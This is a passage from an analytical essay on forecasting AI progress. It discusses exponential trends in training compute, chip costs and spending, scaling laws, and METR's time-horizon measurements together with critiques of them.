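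### Schrittwieser's predictions

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, argued for relying on trend lines in a September 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared the debate about AI with the first weeks of Covid-19, when commentators treated a pandemic as a remote possibility long after the growth in cases had made it predictable. In his view, people see AI make programming mistakes and conclude that it will never reach human level, or they notice little difference when chatting with two successive models and conclude that progress has stopped.

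He contrasted these impressions with METR's time horizons and GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that compares AI with experienced professionals on realistic work from 44 occupations. He extended both trends and predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, that at least one would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026, and that models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

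The eight-hour prediction came true for software tasks if succeeding 50% of the time is enough. 80,000 Hours reports that models now complete software engineering tasks that take a professional a full day. The prediction fails if models must succeed 80% of the time, because METR's May 2026 figure for the length of tasks they complete that reliably was just over three hours. An employer would probably want a success rate above 80% before leaving a system alone for a day.

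His prediction about matching experts runs to the end of 2026, and whether it comes true will depend on what counts as a match. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) praises GDPval's careful design but argues that complex benchmarks are a fundamentally flawed way to anticipate when AI can do people's jobs. A model could therefore equal the professionals on GDPval and still be unable to replace them. The prediction for 2027 will be hard to prove wrong because "frequently" and "many tasks" are vague.

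Extrapolating trends has produced other successful forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that people who use this method had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, and it accepts recent claims that AI now does.

### Tasks AI cannot yet attempt

A trend line needs past scores, so it is little help with tasks at which every AI still scores near zero. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter, that this makes forecasts too low. He accepts that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks AI can already do at a basic level. But he expects most future economic gains to come from tasks AI cannot do yet, and thinks forecasters who start from present abilities imagine only a cheaper, more reliable version of today's AI.

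In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules, a limit that machine learning then removed. Later in the decade economists described AI as a cheap way of making predictions, because that was what AI systems then did well. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of important AI abilities did not include question answering, programming, mathematics or image generation.

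Erdil makes the same objection to the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu starts from the 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, that language models could affect. Automation would be profitable for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, and would cut their cost by about 15%. Erdil considers this calculation reasonable for somewhat better language models, but objects to keeping the 20% fixed for a decade.

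For tasks without a trend, Erdil reasons from the human brain, which learns over a lifetime with about 10²⁴ operations. That amount can therefore be enough if the learning algorithm is good, but nobody knows how much computation it would take to find such an algorithm. Erdil assumes that the answer is equally likely to fall in any tenfold step between the total developers have used so far (10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations) and his upper bound for evolution (10⁴⁵). He expects the total used to grow a thousandfold by 2030. That covers three of the 15 to 19 steps, a chance of 16–20%, and he halves the upper figure to allow for errors in the model. He thinks the resulting 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 is too low, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

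The examples are more convincing than the calculation, which spreads the probability evenly over the steps for lack of better information and would give a different answer with a different spread. But mathematics has since provided an example of the error he describes. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

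### Capability and economic effects

A forecast of economic growth combines a judgement about how capable AI will become with one about how a given level of capability will affect the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for these judgements separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. Respondents, including 69 economists and 52 AI experts, each gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030, then forecast the economy under each scenario. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

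The economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%, but their median forecast for annual growth was 2.5%, close to the recent rate. Even under rapid progress, they expected only 3.3% in the years to 2030 and 3.5% by mid-century. AI experts expected 5.3% by mid-century in that scenario. Experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

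Scoring only the growth forecast could therefore make the economists seem right to have doubted the technology when they were wrong. If AI progress is rapid, which they considered only 14% likely, and growth is still 2.5% in 2030, their growth forecast would be perfect even though their capability forecast was poor.

The economic forecasts that people can already check have a mixed record. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. The AI Digest's forecasters were wrong about AI revenue by a factor of almost two, a larger error than in any of their benchmark forecasts. They also expected much more public concern than there was. Revenue is an awkward measure because it shows what customers pay for AI, not how much more they produce with it.

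### Straight lines, caution and the choice of measure

Few of the forecasts that were too low were linear. Many people in the AI Digest survey expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which is exponential growth. Part of their error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 and grew 4.8-fold, whereas tripling would have brought it to only $19.2 billion. The panel's time-horizon forecast was also exponential. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is a doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run rate METR first reported.

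The students in Wagenaar and Timmers's study also used growth factors that were too small, but they could calculate the right one from the numbers they were given. Forecasters had to estimate the growth of AI revenue in 2025 before it happened.

Todd's mistakes, by his own account, came mostly from caution. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. One mistake was closer to the laboratory bias. He had not appreciated that on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so he thought low scores were further from success than they were.

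Whether a forecast looks too low or too high can depend on the measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher guesses that time horizons on software tasks like METR's will exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks instead at the work that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI. He finds that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools) and nine minutes at Google. By that measure, *AI 2027* overestimated task lengths more than a hundredfold. These figures cover messy work that benchmarks leave out, but they are not a clean test either, because staff choose which jobs to hand over and may pass on the awkward ones.

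The record is so short that it is hard to tell whether low forecasts reflect caution or bias. A forecaster who thinks a trend is equally likely to continue or slow, and predicts the midpoint, will be too low whenever the trend continues. Over many unrelated trends, these errors would be offset by forecasts that were too high for trends that slowed. But AI benchmarks tend to rise together, so a few years of continued progress provide little more than one independent test of the forecasts.

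## What grows exponentially: computing power, spending and efficiency

Forecasters who extend trends in AI rely on inputs such as chips, the money to pay for them and methods that need fewer calculations. The usual summary of these inputs is training compute. Training compute for the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Moore's law, a doubling every two years, amounts to growth of only 41% a year. Rising spending explains most of the fivefold growth, and better chips explain a small part.

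### The falling cost of computation

Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, but someone training a model cares more about how much computation a dollar buys. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computing performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the measure, since clerks calculated by hand. That is 41 to 46 doublings. He also found that progress became much faster around the Second World War. The exponential trend is therefore older than the microchip, and it continued through the change from vacuum tubes to transistors.

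Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It calculates this by dividing the total computing performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, somewhat faster than the 2.3 years in an older estimate that Epoch AI lists for ordinary processors.

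Performance per dollar grew in spurts. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips. Anyone who fitted a trend in mid-2024 would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped. The longer record is steadier. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in nine years, or again 49% a year.

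These figures use purchase prices and the peak performance listed on specification sheets, but many AI developers rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly rental price of a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Prices can rise even as the technology improves if demand grows faster than supply.

### How the growth rates multiply

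The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it times the computation each dollar buys, so their growth rates multiply. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.49, the yearly growth in computation per dollar, gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute that Epoch measures directly. On a logarithmic scale, spending contributes about three-quarters of the growth and better chips one-quarter. If budgets stopped rising, compute per run would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold.

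A similar calculation works for the whole industry. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will put more than $720 billion into capital expenditure in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. Their spending is thus growing about 1.7-fold a year, and 1.7 times 1.49 is about 2.5. Epoch AI finds the same 2.5-fold annual growth in the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter. The match is partly luck, since capital expenditure also pays for buildings and ordinary servers.

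Developers also improve their algorithms, so a model needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute required halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, it falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Uncertainty in yearly growth |
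|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 4× to 6× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 6.6 months | no interval given |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 1.36× to 1.66× |
| Computing capacity of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | no interval given |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training | 2.8× | 8 months | 1.8× to 5.3× |

Epoch AI's interval for training compute covers a wide range of outcomes. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 and sixfold growth by nearly 8,000. Estimates also depend on the choice of models and starting date. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1-fold annual growth for the most notable AI models since 2010, and Epoch AI gives 4.4-fold over the same period. Recent figures are less certain because Epoch AI has little data on the compute used for closed models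 released after early 2025.

Multiplying fivefold growth in compute by 2.8-fold growth in efficiency gives 14-fold growth in what researchers call effective compute. The result could be as low as sevenfold if both estimates are too high, or as high as about 32-fold if both are too low. The multiplication also assumes that algorithms would improve just as much without more compute. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) question this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They attribute most of the efficiency gain they could explain to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor increases with the amount of compute. If they are right, part of the gain credited to algorithms depends on developers continuing to scale up.

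Efficiency gains also lower the price of using a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Better hardware accounts for a factor of 1.49 a year, and better algorithms and tougher competition together account for the remaining 3.4 to 6.7. Epoch AI's estimates range from ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, so a single rate would be misleading. These declines apply to results that a model has already achieved, but according to *The Price of Progress*, much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required models that cost more to run.

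### Scaling laws

A scaling law relates a model's prediction error to the resources that went into training it. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss L falls as a power of the training compute C:

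L = (C₀/C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant. The relationship is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and some of the trends in the study held over more than seven powers of ten. Because the exponent is small, halving the loss requires compute to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million. If compute grows fivefold a year, that takes ln(2^20)/ln 5, or roughly 8.6 years. It takes ten years at fourfold growth and 7.7 years at sixfold.

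Each year of fivefold growth in compute cuts the loss by 7.7%. A model family that starts at a loss of 3.0 would reach 2.77 after one year, then 2.55, 2.36, 2.17 and 2.01, while its compute grew 3,125-fold. On an ordinary chart, compute rises steeply while the loss falls in nearly a straight line. Exponential growth in compute can therefore produce steady, modest gains on the measure that developers are training the model to improve.

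A model with a loss of 3.0 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 1.5, it would be choosing among four or five. Those numbers alone don't show how much the improvement is worth or which jobs the better model could do.

The simple formula also has to fail eventually, because it lets the loss fall towards zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) added a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

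L = 1.69 + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. If developers divide their compute optimally between N and D, the part of the loss above 1.69 falls with compute to the power 0.34 × 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. Halving that part takes roughly 90 times the compute, or 2.8 years of fivefold annual growth. The same kind of training therefore looks far more productive when one counts only the error that a better model could remove. The two studies used different text, so their losses are not directly comparable, but a floor of 1.69 would mean that a loss of 3.0 could never be halved to 1.5.

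Hoffmann and colleagues also showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Their Chinchilla model, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on more text, outperformed a 280-billion-parameter model that had used the same amount of compute.

A larger change came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models. Developers train such models further by reinforcement learning, in which the model works through problems in steps and training strengthens the steps that led to correct answers. Because the goal of this training is to solve problems, an exponent measured on next-token prediction no longer describes the whole process. Developers can also use more compute when the model answers by letting it reason for longer. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on a mathematics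 competition rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of both kinds of compute. Equal gains still required multiplying the compute, but they were now gains in problems solved rather than in next-token prediction. Epoch AI finds that its capabilities index has risen faster since reasoning models appeared.

### Does technology in general grow exponentially?

Some economists doubt that productivity grows exponentially. Most growth models assume that total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, rises by a constant percentage each year. Thomas Philippon found in *Additive Growth* (2022) that a constant amount per year fits the data better, apart from rare breaks at which the amount changes, such as one in the United States around 1930. On this view, new ideas add to existing knowledge instead of multiplying it. If productivity starts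 at 100 and gains two points a year, it grows by 2% in the first year but by only 1% a year after 50 years.

Computing is the obvious exception, since a quantity that has doubled more than 40 times does not fit a straight line by any of Nordhaus's measures. But this doesn't refute Philippon, whose subject is the whole economy. Productivity can rise in a straight line while computation gets cheaper by a third every year, if computers do only part of the work or if each additional calculation is worth less than the last.

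Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip density kept growing at a constant percentage rate, as Moore's law describes, only because the industry kept expanding its research effort.

I think this is the more useful comparison for AI, where developers also sustain progress by increasing the input, but much faster. An 18-fold increase over roughly four decades is about 7% a year, which a chip industry in a growing world economy could keep up for a long time. Training costs that rise 3.5-fold a year increase 18-fold in less than two and a half years.

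### What could end the growth

Compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer, but that source of growth may end soon. Epoch AI finds that the time developers spend on a run has grown 1.4-fold a year, and expects it to reach about nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Runs longer than that don't make economic sense, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster.

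Chip production has its own bottlenecks. An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculating, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, joined by a process called advanced packaging. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging but only about 12% of advanced logic dies, according to Epoch AI. Factories could therefore have made many more dies, but not many more finished chips. Epoch AI describes packaging as the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory has since become the largest expense, at 63% of component costs, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

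According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (*AI data centers*), and its computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Computing capacity can grow faster than power because newer chips do more with each watt. A gigawatt site, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, takes around two years to build. Developers therefore have to commit to the power they will need in 2028 well before they know how much demand there will be.

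Capital spending by Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle now exceeds the cash from their operations. In the first nine months of 2026 they spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, twice as much as a year earlier, while their operating cash rose 29% to $542.9 billion. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) notes that this had not happened before in records that go back to 2011. The companies have started to borrow more and have cut share buybacks by 83%, though cutting buybacks frees cash only once.

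In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months, as PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports. Alphabet expects to spend considerably more in 2027, while Oracle expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and then fall, according to udn's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

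Sources disagree on whether capital is already the main limit. The Information calls it the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that each gigawatt costs up to $50 billion and a projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, for a total near $7 trillion. That is about seven times the just over $1 trillion that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) forecasts the largest cloud companies will spend in 2027.

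Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) takes the opposite view, using Anthropic as a test case. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion construction programme, and lenders have since provided nearly that much. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will lease. The chip company Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that sum if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without such a guarantee, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. The deal shows that a fast-growing AI company can borrow far more than it earns. It is weaker evidence about borrowing in a downturn, because the guarantors also depend on AI. Google backs some of the data-centre leases, and its parent Alphabet is spending more cash than it brings in.

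For now, physical supply seems to be a tighter limit than money. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter instead of the planned $50 billion because other companies delivered computing capacity late, and its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*; udn). If Microsoft had been short of money, it would have turned down capacity that was ready. The rise in rental prices also suggests a shortage of working chips. The effect of electricity is harder to isolate, since a delayed data centre may be waiting for a grid connection, a building or chips.

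Capital is likely to become the tighter limit within a few years, because the leading developers have been growing faster than the industry that supplies them. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, while the world's total only tripled in 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

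Fourfold growth from that point would require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would pass $100 trillion in 2034, roughly the size of today's world economy. Epoch AI still expects current trends to continue through 2030, but its May newsletter calls the growth in compute unsustainable unless AI greatly accelerates the economy. Both could be right if the slowdown comes around the end of the decade, although the newsletter suggests it could begin earlier.

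A slowdown in spending would not immediately stop progress. If the industry spent the same amount every year and chips kept improving at 49% a year, each year's purchases would still provide about 50% more computing capacity than the previous year's. Developers could also train new models on the chips they already had, and better algorithms would get more out of those chips.

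## Whether AI capability is growing exponentially

Compute and spending have grown exponentially, but model capability need not grow the same way. The best evidence that capability itself grows exponentially is METR's time horizons, which have doubled every few months on software tasks. Over the same years, growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been closer to linear. Both can accurately describe the same progress, so part of the disagreement is about which units to use, and the rest is about whether growth has begun to slow.

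### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's current set, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar problems, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task comes with instructions and a program that marks the result pass or fail.

To find a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. Where METR has no usable human times, its researchers estimate the length, as they did for 26 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

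Each AI then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its passes and failures. The formula in METR (2026) is equivalent to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. METR estimates h and β separately for each AI. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half whatever the value of β, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours, but the 80% time horizon is only about 70 minutes.

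A two-hour time horizon describes how difficult a task is, measured by how long it takes people, and AIs usually finish several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. People often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an AI with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so they are closer to a freelancer's times than to an experienced employee's. One of the original paper's main authors warns in METR (2026) that many readers overstate how precise the measurements are.

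### The series and its doubling times

METR first estimated in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the original 170 tasks with the current 228 and remeasured 14 models. The table shows some of the results, in minutes.

| Model | Released | Original tasks | Current tasks | 95% interval, current tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
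| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The same models got different time horizons when the tasks changed. GPT-4's time horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

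| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, current tasks | Growth per year, current tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

METR did not test the models from before 2023 on the current tasks, so the first row uses their original values in both columns.

The doubling time gets shorter down the table, whereas exponential growth at one constant rate would keep it about the same in every row. Either time horizons have grown faster than exponentially, or they moved from one exponential to a steeper one around 2024. Forecasts depend heavily on which explanation is right, because a one-hour time horizon would reach about four hours after a year at the slowest rate in the table and 17 hours at the fastest.

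### A straight line and an exponential compared

The first and third rows of the table of models allow a simple test. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the time horizon rose 17-fold, from 3.5 to 60 minutes, in just under two years. A linear forecast from those two points adds about 2.4 minutes a month and gives 87 minutes in February 2026. If the time horizon instead kept doubling every 174 days, as it did on average between the two models, it would reach about four hours by then.

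Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month, and METR put its time horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes. The exponential forecast was too low by a factor of three and the linear one by a factor of eight.

The two starting values are uncertain, and a fair test should account for that. Using the ends of their intervals that give the steepest rise, the straight line reaches just over two and a half hours. The exponential reaches anywhere from about one hour to more than 13, depending on which ends are used. The measured value is therefore far outside the straight line's range but within the exponential's.

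A shorter stretch of data would not have distinguished linear from exponential growth. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, nine months later, the time horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes. A straight line through those two points gives 6.5 hours for February 2026, and an exponential gives 8.3 hours. The measurement errors are much larger than that difference.

### The March correction and the limits of the tasks

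The comparison mixes estimates from before and after a correction. METR's fitting procedure had penalized large values of β, which made every curve flatter than the data warranted. For a strong AI, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty inflated its time horizon. When METR fixed the mistake on 3 March 2026, estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. The 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is a corrected value, but the 3.5 and 60 minutes are not. The correction had a smaller effect on earlier models, so it can't explain why the result was so far above both forecasts.

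Other choices change the estimate more. METR found that counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success would lower Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though the model's score would be higher. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve and move the 50% point towards longer tasks. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowers the figure to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

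The task lengths are also noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are probably overestimated, for the same reason that the top scorer on a difficult test has usually had some luck. Correcting for this would lower the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 by perhaps 25–40%, although METR considers the size of the effect very uncertain. METR's lowest estimate, about five hours, applies this correction and uses only private tasks.

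Even five hours is more than the exponential forecast of four. Growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes to five hours implies a doubling about every five months. The uncertainty about METR's method is therefore large enough to change the estimated doubling time, but too small to make a linear trend fit.

A bigger problem is that the AIs now fail few of the tasks. No task is longer than 30 hours, and METR's progress report for February called the current set "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). To estimate the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that are shorter and enough that are longer. In May, when it added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR therefore can't tell from the current tasks whether exponential growth continued after the spring of 2026.

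### The same progress on two scales

Epoch AI puts the recent rise in the ECI at about 15 points a year. Apart from the acceleration in 2024, the best score has risen in nearly a straight line. On METR's current tasks, the time horizon has doubled almost three times a year since 2023, so each doubling corresponds to about five ECI points.

GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI and had a time horizon of 214 minutes. If both trends continued, the best AI would score 165 with a time horizon of 28.5 hours after one year, and 180 with a time horizon of 228 hours after two. The ECI score would rise by 15 points each year while the time horizon multiplied by eight, yet either could be calculated from the other.

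The two formulas explain why this happens. In the ECI's formula, an AI's score on a benchmark depends on C − D, where C is the AI's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. In METR's formula, success on a task depends on ln h − ln t, where h is the AI's time horizon and t is the task's length. The formulas are the same if C = ln h and D = ln t, so linear growth in C would be exponential growth in h.

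Five points per doubling is only a rough conversion, and with the faster doubling time since 2024 it would be 3.7 points. A third measure is the share of METR's tasks that an AI completes, which rises by about six percentage points with each doubling of the time horizon. Progress on this measure also looks linear, at least until the share approaches 100%.

### Whether any scale has equal steps

One critic of both measures argues that the question of which curve shows AI's true capability has no answer, because no existing scale has meaningful intervals.

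A claim that AI capability is speeding up requires a scale on which each unit always represents the same improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature. A claim that capability has doubled also requires a true zero, which the Celsius scale lacks. Test scores can usually show who is better, but not by how much. A score of six out of ten on a mathematics test is 50% higher than a score of four, but it doesn't make the person 50% better at mathematics.

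The ECI has the same problem, on this view, because its intervals depend on the curve its designers assumed. With a logistic curve, a model whose benchmark score rises from 27% to 50% gains one unit, and a model whose score rises from 27% to 88% gains three. Another curve might fit the data equally well and give different distances between models. Researchers also write new benchmarks to separate the latest AIs, so an apparent change in the speed of progress could come from the change in tests.

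Time horizons look more promising because minutes are real units with a real zero, but the time people need tends to multiply as a task gets harder for them. A child may answer a times-table question in seconds, while an educated adult might need weeks with the textbooks to answer one from a doctoral mathematics exam. If steady increases in difficulty multiply human working time, then steady progress by AI will appear as exponential growth in minutes.

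Taking minutes as a direct measure of capability also leads to the odd conclusion that AI advanced more in the roughly ten weeks between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 than in its entire history up to Opus 4.5. After the correction, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes, a gain of 426.

The critic also questions the acceleration in 2024, which appears in both measures. METR combines 66 very short tasks with a set of longer ones. A longer task usually requires many successive steps, so a small improvement at each step can considerably raise the chance of finishing it. Progress could then look faster once AIs moved on to the longer tasks. The ECI gained many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and reasoning at about the time reasoning models appeared. Both curves might have bent upwards for a similar reason, in which case they don't confirm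 each other.

These are good reasons not to treat either curve as a measurement of intelligence, but they matter less for forecasts about specific tasks. An employer who wants to know when AI will be able to complete a week-long programming job needs the trend in task length to hold, but doesn't need to know how much more capable such an AI would be in general. Changing the scale doesn't change when an AI passes a given mark. It does change which curve looks like the natural continuation, so a forecaster still has to justify extending a straight line on one scale rather than another. The main justification for extending the exponential is that, with task length measured in minutes, it has done better so far than a straight line.

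### The stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR publishes how each AI did on each task, so some of the critic's worry can be tested. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The two statisticians instead estimated the relationship from the data.

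They found that a task's difficulty for an AI rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the new curve was just fitting noise by dividing the task families into five groups, fitting their models to four and predicting the results on the fifth. Their models predicted better than METR's straight-line assumption on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from AIs with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs the evidence is too weak to show an improvement. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

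GPT-4's time horizon of 3.5 minutes falls in the flat stretch, so its exact value is less informative than the later ones. This doesn't affect most of the growth in the worked comparison, because that growth took place above 30 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend itself. Neither their models nor METR's use release dates, so the growth over time is a finding rather than an assumption. But Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, on a scale not measured in minutes. After they stretched and shifted this scale to match METR's logarithmic chart, the two were almost identical. This suggests that METR's chart may reflect general ability at software tasks better than the literal length of task an AI can do. If so, the chart's straight line shows ability rising at a steady rate, much as the ECI does.

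The relationship between task length and difficulty could change again beyond the range of the current tasks. If, say, tasks that take humans a month were no harder than tasks that take a week, time horizons could jump fourfold with little real progress. If the month-long tasks were much harder, time horizons could stall while AIs kept improving.

### Has the curve already bent?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) challenge the claim of exponential growth more directly in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They accept METR's measurements but argue that the time horizons follow an S-curve that is already past its steepest point. They use the original time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best-fitting S-curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR fitted the same kind of curve in its original paper and found an inflection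 point far in the future.

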